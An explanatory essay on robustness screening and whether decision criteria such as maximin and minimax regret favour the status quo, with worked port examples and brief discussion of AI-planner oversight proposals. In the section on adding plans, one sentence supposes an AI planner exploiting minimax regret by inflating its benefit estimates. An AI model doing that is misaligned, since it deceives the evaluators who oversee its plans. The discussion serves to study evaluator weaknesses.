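# Does Robustness Screening Reject Ambitious Plans?

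## Robustness screening and the charge of conservatism

Robustness screening is a way of choosing among plans when nobody can confidently predict the future. An analyst works out how each plan would fare in many possible futures and rejects those that do badly in too many of them, or too badly in any. Each future is one fully specified way the world might turn out. For a water utility, it could be a particular run of rainfall, temperature and demand over the next forty years. Engineers and policy analysts have applied the approach to reservoirs, flood defences and climate policy, where wrong decisions are expensive to undo.

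Critics argue that robustness screening is conservative because a plan that must hold up under almost all conditions will usually change little. They say it eliminates proposals with large but uncertain benefits early and leaves present policy in place. This criticism matters more now that some AI researchers propose having AI systems write plans and people screen them. A consistently cautious filter could remove the proposals that made an AI planner worth having, as well as those that would have done the most damage.

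### Why analysts stopped planning for one forecast

The textbook way to choose under uncertainty is to list the possible outcomes, estimate a probability for each, and pick the plan with the highest expected value, the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. An insurer with decades of claims data can do this well, but a government choosing an energy policy for the next fifty years has no such record from which to estimate probabilities.

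Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022), a philosophical study of robustness as a decision rule, describes a scale of uncertainty, due to W. E. Walker and colleagues, on which the insurer and the government sit far apart. Statistical uncertainty, where probabilities describe the situation adequately, is near the top. Below it, analysts can list a range of outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Lower still, they lack a sound basis even for the list, and at the bottom they do not know what they do not know. The lower part of the scale is usually called deep uncertainty, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works or how likely its possible futures are. Because disagreement is enough, two ministries that each feel sure of their own forecast can face deep uncertainty together. Helgeson's *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018) also counts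 disputes over which actions are open and what their outcomes are worth.

An analyst who sticks with expected value in such a case has to supply a best guess for the probabilities, as the philosopher John Broome recommends for climate policy. The objection, as Mogensen and Thorstad reconstruct it, is that the plan that looks best on that guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, on other probability assignments that the evidence fails to rule out. Where risks are well defined, however, advocates of robustness also want analysts to look for the optimal plan.

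There is also a practical complaint about planning around forecasts. Helgeson describes how climate adaptation planners used to begin with the most detailed regional forecast they could get and then devise options to suit it. The forecasts were costly, and the modellers had to choose which variables to get right before anyone knew which ones mattered to the decision. If the forecast was also overconfident, planners considered too narrow a range of actions. This bears on the charge of conservatism, because it means that planning around a forecast can also narrow the options.

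The alternative is to start from a plan and ask when it would fail. Helgeson's example, from work by Brown and colleagues, concerns the reservoirs that supply metropolitan Boston. The first plan considered is to leave the system as it is. The analysts require a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any given year, then work out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss that standard. This divides the possible climates into a group that is too dry and a group that is wet enough. Only then do they need climate scientists, who now face the much easier question of how plausible the dry group is.

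Helgeson acknowledges that a pass/fail threshold hides differences in performance. Every climate in the dry group counts as a failure, whether reliability falls slightly or far short of 95%. A plan that barely meets the threshold also gets the same mark as one that far exceeds it.

### Robust Decision Making, step by step

The best-known version of this approach is Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed around 2000 at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Analysts propose plans, test them against many possible futures, find where they fail, revise them, and compare the remaining plans. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the procedure with Robalino and Lempert's 2000 study of whether governments should supplement a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology.

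Robalino and Lempert proposed taxes alone, subsidies alone, and the two together. To test these policies, they built a simulated population of energy users whose choices affect the wider economy, which in turn affects their later choices. Some of the model's inputs were well known, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation, about 280 parts per million. For others the literature gave only a range. For example, the strength of economic growth's response to the cost of energy could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.1 on the usual scale. There were far too many possible combinations to try them all, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest, each of which was treated as one future.

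The two researchers next looked for the conditions under which each policy did badly. They narrowed the inputs to the five that mattered most to the decision and measured each policy by its regret, the gap in a given future between its outcome and that of the best available policy. The combined policy could beat the tax alone when energy users differed in their preferences and either new technologies became cheaper with scale or users learned from using them.

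Robalino and Lempert mapped how the best policy depends on two probabilities, the chance of severe climate damage and the chance that the economy departs from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy did better wherever both probabilities were moderate or large, and the tax alone did better where both were small.

The last step is revision. Because the 1,611 futures were only a sample, the analysts went back to the full range of possibilities to look for counterexamples, futures in which their recommendation would fail. A counterexample can lead them to consider a new policy or narrow the range of plausible futures, and then repeat the analysis. The computer searched for most of the time it took to write the paper and found none.

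The charge of conservatism may apply less to Robust Decision Making than to simple robustness screening. Robust Decision Making is meant to lay out trade-offs for people to weigh, and Lempert and colleagues have written that it "does not determine the best strategy." When a plan fails in some futures, the analysts learn where to strengthen it. Simple screening drops a plan that fails too often. An ambitious plan, with large expected benefits and widely spread outcomes, could therefore survive the full procedure in an amended form but be rejected by simple screening.

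The standard is also loose. A robust plan has small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, but Mogensen and Thorstad found no account of how small the regret must be, and they presume that decision-makers set the threshold themselves. Someone also has to choose the futures. Saying that a plan does well in most of them requires counting them, and Mogensen and Thorstad worry that this implicitly reintroduces the probabilities that analysts had said they could not supply. A screen can therefore be harsh because of its rule, or because an analyst set a strict threshold or chose mostly futures that suit the present system.

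### When the planner is an AI system

In the cases so far, people both wrote and judged the plans. In several proposals for the safe use of advanced AI, an AI system (the planner) proposes plans, and some separate combination of people, models and tests (the evaluator) judges them.

Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued against picturing advanced AI as one all-purpose agent, calls his version the Open Agency Model. Generative models, which produce varied outputs on request, write many different plans for the same goal. Independent critics help people compare the plans and choose one. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in increments, within a budget and a schedule, and monitors report back so that people can revise it. Drexler separates these roles for safety, because a single system that plans in private and then acts may hide what it is doing, whereas people can inspect a written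 plan. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* keeps the same division and leaves the choice among plans to people, while AI advisers point out problems and clarify the trade-offs.

Drexler stresses that a division of labour does not imply a division of competence, and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of the roles. People may therefore have to choose among plans they could not have written. Stress-testing is attractive in that case because a reviewer can see that a plan fails in a simulated drought without following the reasoning behind it. Drexler also remarks that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. This filter is separate from robustness screening, though a very unusual plan might fail both.

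A second proposal, David "davidad" Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, automates the stress test. It separates learning a model of the world from planning against that model, and both from acting in real time. The world-model is in effect a large family of models, which people are supposed to understand as well as they understand existing science. A learning algorithm looks for policies that do well against it, while a simulator constructs ways the current policy could go wrong and feeds these back. This resembles the RAND loop of test and revision, except that people do not take part in the loop. Before a policy goes into operation, the people with a stake in the outcome receive reports on it and on where the world is heading without it, and decide collectively whether to go ahead.

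LessWrong's reference entry *Open Agency Architecture* dates this early sketch to December 2022, and by March 2024 Dalrymple was calling it largely outdated. He had by then taken the idea to the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where he led a programme on it. ARIA (2024) described the aim as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. In May 2026 his successor Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, judged that timely international agreement on such a gatekeeper had become less likely, and emphasised tools for checking AI output. She argues that these tools are needed because AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while the capacity to verify it has lagged. She expects the same gap to open in science,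 engineering and decision-making generally.

Nobody runs a public policy process on either architecture, but a bias in the evaluator would matter more in these proposals than it does in a water utility that compares four options. Drexler notes that most of a generative model's outputs are discarded in routine use. If an evaluator rejects 999 of every 1,000 plans, even a slight, consistent preference can determine what kind of plan gets through.

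### Three claims inside one charge

"Conservative" can mean that a screen favours whatever is already in place, that it favours small changes over large ones, or that it marks plans down because their outcomes vary, even when they vary for the better. People often merge these claims because the typical example is a bold programme, compared with the present one, whose results could range from disaster to triumph. But the claims are distinct, since a sea dyke is a very large change that narrows the range of outcomes, and a lottery ticket is a tiny change with a small chance of a very large gain.

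The status-quo claim is that the existing arrangement gets an advantage simply because it exists. For example, a household considers switching to another broadband provider at about the same price. They look for ways the new company might let them down, find several, and stay where they are without checking the old company for the same problems. The change would have been trivial and the two services are about equally erratic, so neither the size of the change nor the spread of outcomes explains the decision.

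Analysts can build in this advantage without meaning to, most obviously by exempting the present system from the test. They can also set a standard that no plan meets, which leaves present policy in place. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that a rule permitting only plans that are best on every probability distribution the evidence allows would presumably permit none of the policies in the carbon-tax study. The baseline for measuring harm can have the same effect. Ammann gives, as an example of a safety specification, an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Doing nothing passes any such limit, even if conditions are steadily getting worse, because it adds no harm relative to itself.

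To test the claim that robustness screening favors the status quo, an analyst would enter present policy as one more candidate, remove the labels, and run the screen. The claim holds if present policy survives with outcomes that would eliminate another option, or if reviewers change their verdict when they learn which option is current. A proof that a particular rule must return the current option under stated conditions would also support the claim, at least for that rule. If the screen rejects present policy whenever its outcomes fall short, as they do for the untouched Boston reservoirs in the dry climates, the claim is false of that screen.

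The small-change claim is that, among plans that all depart from the present, robustness screening favours those that depart least. Suppose a homeowner's roof leaks in two places, and she can patch it or replace it. She patches it because patching seems unable to go badly wrong, whereas replacing it might run over budget or uncover rot in the beams. She has no attachment to the leaking roof and has already decided to change it, but she has favoured the smaller job. If the whole roof is near the end of its life, the patch will do badly in every wet year.

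The evidence would favor this claim if, across many analyses, the winning plans were close to present policy even where present policy fails in a large share of futures. Stronger evidence would come from matched pairs in which a large plan loses to a small one although the large plan's outcomes are no more widely spread. The claim would fail if large plans regularly won where minor corrections did not address the underlying problem. Any such test has to define "large" beforehand, since ranking plans by cost, by the number of people affected and by difficulty of reversal may give three different orders.

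The spread claim does not depend on an existing arrangement. A graduate has two job offers that both guarantee £30,000 a year, and one adds a bonus of £20,000 in good years and nothing in bad ones. The job with the bonus never pays less. If she asks only whether each salary covers her rent and bills, she will rate the offers equal and give no credit for the bonus. If she prizes a predictable income, she may count the bonus against the job and rank it second. Critics of robustness screening usually have the second response in mind, although a pass mark like the one in Boston encourages the first.

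A simple experiment can show whether a criterion penalizes upward spread or just gives it no credit. The experiment improves a plan's results in the good futures, keeps them fixed in the bad and middling ones, and screens the plan again. A fall in rank would confirm that the criterion penalizes upward spread. An unchanged rank would show only that the criterion gives it no credit, and a rise would refute the claim for that criterion. The bad outcomes have to stay fixed because most ambitious plans vary in both directions, and a screen may reject one because of its losses.

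## One ambitious plan under seven criteria

To screen plans, an analyst needs a criterion, a rule that turns each plan's results across all the futures into a score. Two criteria can rank the same plans differently, and an invented example with small numbers shows why.

A town owns an ageing cargo port. It can keep running the port as it is (the status quo), resurface the quay and buy a second crane (the incremental plan), or build a deep-water terminal (the ambitious plan). Trade booms in future A, grows slowly in future B and stays flat in future C. Payoffs are net gains compared with today, in millions of pounds.

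| Invented example | Future A | Future B | Future C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incremental | 12 | 6 | −2 |
| Ambitious | 100 | 20 | −30 |

In the formulas below, u(p, s) is the payoff of plan p in future s, n is the number of futures, and minₛ and maxₛ are the smallest and largest values over all futures.

### What each criterion selects

Maximin scores a plan by its worst payoff and selects the plan with the highest score:

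minₛ u(p, s)

The worst payoffs are 0, −2 and −30, so maximin selects the status quo. The 100 million that the terminal would earn in a boom does not affect the result. A common objection, which Puppe and Schlag (2006) discuss, is that the choice depends only on the future with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. For example, the analyst might add an earthquake that costs the town 500 million under the status quo, 499 million under the incremental plan and 501 million under the ambitious one. Maximin would then select the incremental plan because the town loses one million less than under the status quo, although no plan prevents the disaster.

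The equal-weight mean treats every future as equally likely and averages the payoffs:

m(p) = (1/n) Σₛ u(p, s)

It gives 0, 5.3 and 30, and the ambitious plan wins easily. This is expected value with equal probabilities filled in.

Some analysts subtract a penalty for variability. One simple version takes the mean minus one standard deviation, a measure of how far the payoffs typically lie from their mean:

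m(p) − √[(1/n) Σₛ (u(p, s) − m(p))²]

The status quo never varies and scores 0. The incremental plan has a mean of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 5.7, so it scores −0.4. The ambitious plan has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 53.5, so it scores −23.5 and comes last. A council that saw only the final scores would not learn that the terminal has by far the best average. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared five criteria on a plan for Europe's energy transition and found it more informative to report the mean and the dispersion separately.

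Minimax regret uses the same measure as the carbon-tax study. With b(s) as the best payoff on offer in future s, a plan's regret there is b(s) − u(p, s). Its score is its largest regret, and the lowest score wins:

maxₛ [b(s) − u(p, s)]

The best payoffs are 100 in A, 20 in B and 0 in C. The regrets in A, B and C are 100, 20 and 0 for keeping the old port; 88, 14 and 2 for the incremental plan; and 0, 0 and 30 for the terminal. The terminal, which is the ambitious plan, wins because its largest regret is 30, compared with 100 for keeping the old port and 88 for the incremental plan.

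McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness*, suggest using regret as the criterion for decision-makers who fear being wrong in hindsight, such as a public water authority that might build a desalination plant nobody turns out to need. In the port example, that fear favours building, because missing a boom costs 100 and building a half-empty terminal costs only 30, although people usually think of it as a reason to hold back.

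Satisficing asks how often a plan is good enough. The analyst sets a threshold c and counts the share of futures in which the plan reaches it:

(number of futures with u(p, s) ≥ c) / n

If the council will not accept a loss of more than 5, the status quo and the incremental plan pass in all three futures and the ambitious plan passes in two. A council that requires a plan to pass in every future therefore rejects the ambitious plan. If the threshold is instead a gain of at least 15, which the town needs to keep its hospital open, the same formula gives a different result: the ambitious plan passes in two futures and the others pass in none.

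The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the worst and best payoffs. The analyst chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 for the worst case and gives the rest to the best:

w · minₛ u(p, s) + (1 − w) · maxₛ u(p, s)

If w is the weight on the worst case, the status quo always scores 0, the incremental plan scores 12 − 14w, and the ambitious plan scores 100 − 130w. The ambitious plan wins when w is below about 0.76, the incremental plan wins between about 0.76 and 0.86, and the status quo wins above that. So the incremental plan wins only if the council cares a lot about the worst case but also gives some weight to other outcomes.

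| Criterion | Status quo | Incremental | Ambitious | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | −2 | −30 | Status quo |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0 | −0.4 | −23.5 | Status quo |
| Equal-weight mean | 0 | 5.3 | 30 | Ambitious |
| Minimax regret (lowest wins) | 100 | 88 | 30 | Ambitious |
| Satisficing, loss no greater than 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Status quo and incremental tie |
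| Satisficing, gain of at least 15 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Ambitious |
| Hurwicz, w = 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −4 | Incremental |

Such disagreement also occurs with less lopsided payoffs. In *Maximin Safety*, Gulko and Leung (2015) give an example with two futures, four options and payoffs between 1 and 9. Maximin selects the option with a payoff of 4 in both futures, minimax regret selects the one with payoffs of 2 and 7, and a rule based only on the best case selects the one with payoffs of 1 and 9.

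### Where caution enters the calculation

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, break the calculation of any such criterion into three steps. The analyst first expresses performance as the raw payoff, as regret, or as a pass or fail. The analyst then chooses whether to count all futures, only the worst one, or some selection, and finally combines the remaining numbers into one score, for example by averaging them.

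| Criterion | How performance is expressed | Which futures count | How they are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Payoff | The worst | Only one number is left |
| Equal-weight mean | Payoff | All | Mean |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | Payoff | All | Mean less a penalty for spread |
| Minimax regret | Gap from the best plan | The one with the largest gap | Only one number is left |
| Satisficing | Pass or fail | All | Share passed |
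| Hurwicz | Payoff | The worst and the best | Weighted mean |

McPhail and colleagues attribute a criterion's risk aversion mainly to which futures it uses. They give their highest rating for risk aversion to criteria that use only the worst case and a middling one to criteria that use the whole range. They describe the scale as subjective and illustrative, and the port example shows its limits as a guide to conservatism. Maximin and minimax regret both get the top rating, yet maximin selects the status quo and minimax regret selects the terminal. Both use only the worst case, but minimax regret measures it in regret, and the old port's regret is greatest in a boom.

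McPhail and colleagues give the mean-variance criterion, a close relative of the penalty for spread, a middling rating because it uses every future. In the port example, the mean minus one standard deviation still selects the status quo, and this caution comes entirely from how the payoffs are combined. With satisficing, the caution comes from the threshold, so McPhail and colleagues let that criterion fall anywhere on their scale.

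A council therefore cannot make a screen less conservative just by telling its analysts to consider more futures or focus less on the worst one. Analysts who use a spread penalty already consider every future.

### Adding a future in which the old port fails

In futures A to C the status quo never loses anything, which is a generous assumption about an ageing port. If the analyst adds a future D, in which shipping lines switch to vessels too large for the old quay, the payoff is −60 for the status quo, −50 for the incremental plan and −10 for the terminal.

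The worst payoffs for the status quo, incremental and ambitious plans become −60, −50 and −30, so maximin switches from the status quo to the ambitious plan. The equal-weight means are −15, −8.5 and 20. The largest regrets stay at 100, 88 and 30, because none of them arises in D. The ambitious plan now wins under the Hurwicz rule at every weight, and it is still the only plan whose payoff ever reaches 15. Even the mean minus one standard deviation is highest for the ambitious plan, at −29.5, against −33.0 for the incremental plan and −41.0 for the status quo.

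This last result is fragile. The formula above divides the sum of the squared deviations by n, but many statistical packages divide by n − 1, the usual correction when the data are a sample. With that correction, the incremental plan scores −36.8 and the ambitious plan −37.2, so the incremental plan narrowly wins. The change from maximin also depends on how large the losses in D are. If the status quo lost only 20 there and the incremental plan only 15, maximin would select the incremental plan.

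The exception is the loss floor of 5 million. The status quo and the incremental plan each pass in three futures out of four and the ambitious plan in two, so it still ranks last. In D, the ambitious plan misses the floor by 5 million and the status quo by 55 million, but, as with the Boston reservoirs, each miss counts as one failure. Moving the floor from −5 million to −30 million would lift the ambitious plan from last to first, because it never loses more than 30 million and so would pass in every future.

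The 2021 guidance from McPhail and colleagues includes a version that avoids this problem by recording the size of each shortfall instead of only whether a plan fails. Averaged over the four futures, the shortfalls below the floor are 13.75 for the status quo, 11.25 for the incremental plan and 7.5 for the ambitious plan, so the ambitious plan now ranks first. Over A to C alone, it is the only plan with any shortfall and still ranks last, so the ranking still depends on which futures are listed.

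Future D can also be used to test whether a criterion penalises upward spread. Suppose the terminal's payoff in A, the boom, rises from 100 million to 200 million and nothing else changes. On the mean minus one standard deviation, with the original formula, its score falls from −29.5 to −46.2 and it drops from first place to last, so the town would reject the terminal because it did better in a boom. McPhail and colleagues explain that variance treats good and bad deviations from the mean alike. The extra 100 million does not change the terminal's score under maximin or the loss floor.

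How finely the analyst divides the futures can also affect a score. Suppose the analyst replaces the flat-trade future among A, B and C with four slightly different versions that have the same payoffs. The equal-weight mean now covers six futures. The ambitious plan's mean falls to 0 and the incremental plan's is 1.7, so the incremental plan wins, even though there is no new information about trade. This example illustrates Mogensen and Thorstad's worry about counting futures.

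Duplicate futures make no difference to maximin or minimax regret, but those rules depend heavily on a few extreme futures. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that if a planner is choosing how much of one thing to build, and the cost curves are well behaved, at most two futures determine the answer, however many the planner has listed. If the planner is choosing two quantities, at most three futures determine it. They argue that planners who adopt these rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up relying on an equally arbitrary handful of scenarios.

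Anderson and Zachary see an advantage in regret over maximin, because a future in which every plan does about equally badly no longer determines the choice. For example, minimax regret still selects the terminal after the earthquake. They also tested the two rules on random costs between 0 and 1, for three options in two equally likely futures. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the largest regret gave 0.329, a modest gain in a very simple setting.

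### Adding plans to the menu

A weakness of regret is that adding or removing one plan can change the choice between two others, because a plan's regret depends on the best payoff that any plan on the list achieves. In an example from the University of Washington's *Decision Theory* exercises, a diner chooses chocolate cake, hears that the ice cream has run out, and switches to lemon cake. She violates the principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, one common form of which is Chernoff's condition. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that maximin never produces such reversals, because adding or removing options leaves the order of the others unchanged.

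Suppose a consultant proposes a fourth plan for futures A to C, a vast free port on reclaimed land, with claimed payoffs of 300 in A, −50 in B and −100 in C. The best payoff in A is now 300, so the largest regrets become 300 for the status quo, 288 for the incremental plan and 200 for the terminal. The free port's largest regret is 100, so minimax regret selects it, although it loses money in B and C and loses more than any other plan in both.

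The result depends on the claim of 300. If the honest figure were 150, the free port's average payoff would be zero and the terminal would win on minimax regret. The consultant only has to claim slightly more than 200 for the free port to win under that rule. Exaggeration can also change the choice under the equal-weight mean, but the claim would have to exceed 240. On the Hurwicz rule, the 300 claim wins for any weight below about 0.74. Maximin, the spread penalty and both satisficing thresholds still reject the free port. An AI system that proposes plans and estimates their benefits could exploit minimax regret in the same way, deliberately or through over-optimism, unless the evaluator corrects the estimates first.

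A plan can also change the result without winning. Closing the port and selling the land for housing would yield −200 in A and B, where the town would need the port, and 120 in C. If this scheme replaces the free port, the largest regrets are 120 for the status quo, 122 for the incremental plan, 150 for the terminal and 300 for the housing scheme. The housing scheme comes last, but including it changes the choice from the terminal to the status quo. If it yielded 80 in C instead of 120, the incremental plan would win.

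Anderson and Zachary prove that this is general. For any plan that is strictly the best in at least one future, someone can add an option that makes minimax regret select that plan. The added option is extremely good in that future and terrible in every other, so it does not win. Every existing plan then has a large regret in that future, and the plan that was already best there has the smallest of these.

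They point out that this leaves planners open to manipulation when firms submit competing projects. The electricity system operator in Great Britain has used minimax regret in its yearly decisions on which network reinforcements to start. The problem can also arise without manipulation. In one of their examples, a planner considers three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs simply add up. Minimax regret selects only Y when Z is available and both X and Y when it is not, so Z affects whether X is built even though Z is never selected.

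Gulko and Leung note that an option which is worse than some other option in every future never changes the regret of the other options. For example, offering to burn a ten-dollar bill should not affect how someone chooses between lottery tickets. A losing plan can therefore act as a decoy only if it has the highest payoff in some future, so an evaluator who uses minimax regret should check the highest payoff in each future first.

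Another defence is to measure each plan against the median payoff in each future instead of the best. Anderson and Zachary find that their decoy result fails for this version, since one extreme payoff barely moves a median. In the port example, the incremental plan is the middle plan in all three futures, so its gap from the median is always zero and it wins. It still wins when the housing scheme is added, but adding the free port raises the median in A enough for the terminal to win. The median version is therefore harder to manipulate, but it still depends on the menu and favours compromise plans from the start. Anderson and Zachary also show that, under mild conditions, a regret-based rule can avoid menu dependence only if it amounts to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities.

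An analyst also has to decide whether to count a plan that is no longer available when calculating regret. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2016) separate the options a person can still choose from the options used to calculate regret, and ask whether the second set should include lost opportunities. Suppose the council rules out the housing scheme on legal grounds. The status quo wins if the analyst still measures regret against the scheme, but the terminal wins if the analyst deletes it. With an AI planner that writes a thousand plans, the evaluator would face this question for every discarded plan.

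The council would therefore learn very little from hearing only that the terminal had failed robustness screening. It would also need to know the criterion, any threshold, the futures considered, and the other plans on the list, since changing any of these can reverse the result for the same terminal.

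## Theorems on when robust rules keep the status quo

In the port example, maximin selected the status quo until the analyst added a future in which the old port failed. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that under a certain condition, a policy maker who follows maximin should keep the present policy whatever the data show about the alternative. This is the strongest formal support for the charge of conservatism.

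### When maximin ignores the data

The policy maker chooses what share of the population gets a new policy, while the rest keep the present one. She first sees some data, such as trial results from other countries. The results are noisy, and because they come from elsewhere, even unlimited data might not reveal whether the policy would help at home. Economists call this second problem partial identification. A decision rule states, for every possible set of results, what share of people gets the new policy. Two examples are "adopt it for everyone if the estimate is positive" and "never adopt it".

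Let u(old, s) and u(new, s) be the payoffs in future s if everyone gets the old or the new policy. There must be at least one future in which the new policy is no better than the old one. The condition is then:

minₛ u(old, s) = the smallest u(old, s) among futures where u(new, s) ≤ u(old, s)

Never adopting the new policy is a maximin choice if the status quo gives its lowest payoff in at least one future where switching would not help.

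The proof is short. Take any rule, and let q(s) be the share of people that it gives the new policy in future s, averaged over the data which that future could produce. The rule's expected payoff there is:

u(old, s) + q(s) × [u(new, s) − u(old, s)]

In futures where the new policy is no better than the status quo, the bracket is zero or negative. Because q(s) cannot be negative, no rule beats the status quo there. The worst case of every rule is therefore at most the lowest status-quo payoff among those futures. Never adopting makes q(s) zero everywhere, so its worst case is the lowest status-quo payoff among all futures. The condition makes these two payoffs equal, so no rule has a better worst case than never adopting.

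To see how extreme this is, suppose that the present policy always pays 0 and a new one would either gain 100 million or lose 30 million. A trial can tell which, with a one in a thousand chance of error. A government that adopts the policy only after a favourable trial can expect 99.9 million if the policy is good and −0.03 million if it is bad. Maximin rejects the trial-based rule because its worst expected payoff is below 0. A more accurate trial would not change the result unless it were infallible.

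Montiel Olea and colleagues trace the worry back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. The economist Charles Manski proved a similar result in 2004 for a case in which enough data would show whether the innovation works, so the problem does not depend on partial identification. In Manski's case the status quo has the same payoff in every future, so the condition holds automatically. The 2026 theorem extends his result to a status quo whose payoff is uncertain.

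A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. If the data measure the new policy's effect directly, with normally distributed noise, this minimal test eliminates every rule except those that adopt the policy when the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that under partial identification it eliminates no rules, not even one that adopts the policy only after terrible results. Anyone who objects to a rule because it ignores the data therefore needs a more demanding standard, such as regret or expected value.

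### When the guarantee fails

The condition fails when the status quo does worst in futures where the new policy would have been better. In the port example, the old port's worst payoff is −60, in future D, where the terminal would have done better. The terminal is worse than the old port only in future C, where the old port's payoff is 0. The two sides of the condition are therefore −60 and 0, and the theorem no longer guarantees that a robust rule keeps the status quo.

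If the condition fails, keeping the status quo for everyone is ruled out, provided that the list of futures is finite and the new policy can be given to part of the population, with payoffs proportional to the share of people under each policy. When the condition fails, the new policy does better in every future where the old policy has its lowest payoff. Moving a few people to the new policy raises the payoff in all of those futures, and if the number is small enough, no other future becomes the new worst case.

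A simpler version applies when the policy maker knows only a range for each option and any combination of values within the two ranges is possible. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that maximin then selects the option with the higher lower bound. Suppose an existing treatment cures between 20 and 60 patients in every hundred. Maximin prefers a new treatment that cures between 30 and 50, because 30 is more than 20, but rejects one that cures between 10 and 90.

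The proof does not depend on which policy is already in place. With the two options swapped, it shows that a country with an erratic existing policy and a well-understood replacement should switch without looking at the data. The theorem favours an option if switching to the alternative would not improve its worst outcome. That option is often the status quo, since people have seen its results, and in such cases the charge that robust rules favour the status quo is correct. The charge is much weaker where the present arrangement is deteriorating or poorly understood.

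The theorem also shows only that keeping the status quo is a best choice under maximin, not that it is the only one. If the earthquake in the port example cost the town the same under every plan, every rule would have the same worst case, and maximin would give an official no reason to prefer the status quo. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that ties of this kind are typical when both policies could turn out arbitrarily badly.

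### Giving the new policy to part of the population

Minimax regret handles the same choice very differently. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, observes that governments commonly keep the existing treatment unless there is considerable evidence that the new one is better. They therefore treat wrongly adopting a new treatment as worse than wrongly rejecting one, and Manski sees no intrinsic reason for this asymmetry.

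Suppose the planner knows only that the new policy's net effect, if everyone received it, would lie between L, which is negative, and U, which is positive. She gives it to a fraction f of the population. If the policy turns out as well as possible, she regrets leaving out the rest, and the regret is (1 − f) × U. If it turns out as badly as possible, she regrets the people she included, and the regret is f × (−L). Raising f reduces the first and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

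f = U / (U − L)

With L = −30 and U = 100, the fraction is 100/130, or about 77%. The largest regret is then about 23, compared with 30 if everyone gets the policy and 100 if nobody does. Maximin would give the policy to nobody. If the best case were a gain of 10, the fraction would be 25%. It reaches zero only when the planner is sure that the policy cannot help. Exaggerating the best case increases the fraction, so claiming a gain of 300 instead of 100 raises it from 77% to 91%.

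Manski's formula assumes that the planner knows the bounds exactly. When she has only noisy estimates, minimax regret may not give a single answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues study a government that has trial results from other countries and assumes that the effect at home differs from the effect in the most similar country by at most b. If b is less than about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate, only one rule minimizes worst-case regret, and it adopts the policy for everyone if a weighted combination of the estimates is positive. If b is larger, infinitely many rules minimize worst-case regret.

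These rules can lead to different decisions on the same data. One gives the policy to nobody when the estimate is below a certain negative value, to everybody when it is above the matching positive value, and to a share that rises in a straight line in between. Under another, the share follows a smooth curve that never reaches 0 or 100%. Montiel Olea and colleagues plot both rules for values based on an earlier empirical study, with a standard error of 3.9 and b equal to 18.75. If the estimate from the most similar country is 19, the first rule gives the policy to everyone and the second to about 91% of the population. They favour the first because, within a broad class of such rules, it splits the population over the narrowest range of estimates.

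*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reports, from earlier work by Stoye, that minimax regret can also lead a planner to ignore the data when there is severe enough doubt about whether a trial's results apply locally. But the planner does not necessarily keep the status quo in that case. If the planner knows only that the possible gain and loss are equally large, Manski's formula gives the new policy to half the population.

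*Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) calls the tendency of minimax regret to prescribe randomisation "maybe controversial". When the population is split at random, people in identical circumstances are treated differently, although everyone had the same chance beforehand. Manski replies that democracies already accept this in random tax audits, jury service and draft lotteries, though he concedes that some policies cannot be split. A government could vary its carbon rules by household, but each household's emissions affect the global climate.

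The port terminal is also hard to divide, because 77% of a deep-water berth may be useless to the ships it is meant for. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) makes an exception for large fixed costs for this reason. If the choice must be all or nothing, the planner adopts the policy when its best-case gain exceeds its worst-case loss, as the terminal's does.

### What deference to the status quo costs

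Many institutions build in a preference for the present policy. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski weighs the benefits of this deference against the drawback that a society may never learn whether a proposed innovation works. In drug approval, for example, a regulator tests the hypothesis that a new drug is no better than the existing treatment, and if the trial does not reject that hypothesis, no one subsequently gets the drug. Manski objects that such a test controls how often the regulator makes each kind of mistake without considering how much damage the mistakes do.

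Manski's remedy is to apply the minimax-regret fraction repeatedly. Each year the planner calculates the fraction from current knowledge, gives the new policy to that fraction, and uses the results to narrow the bounds for the next year. Manski calls this adaptive minimax regret and illustrates it with a hypothetical school district, where students complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school in four years under the existing curriculum. The district is considering a summer programme to prepare students for high school. It knows nothing about the programme's effect, so the average with the programme could be anything from 0 to 4.

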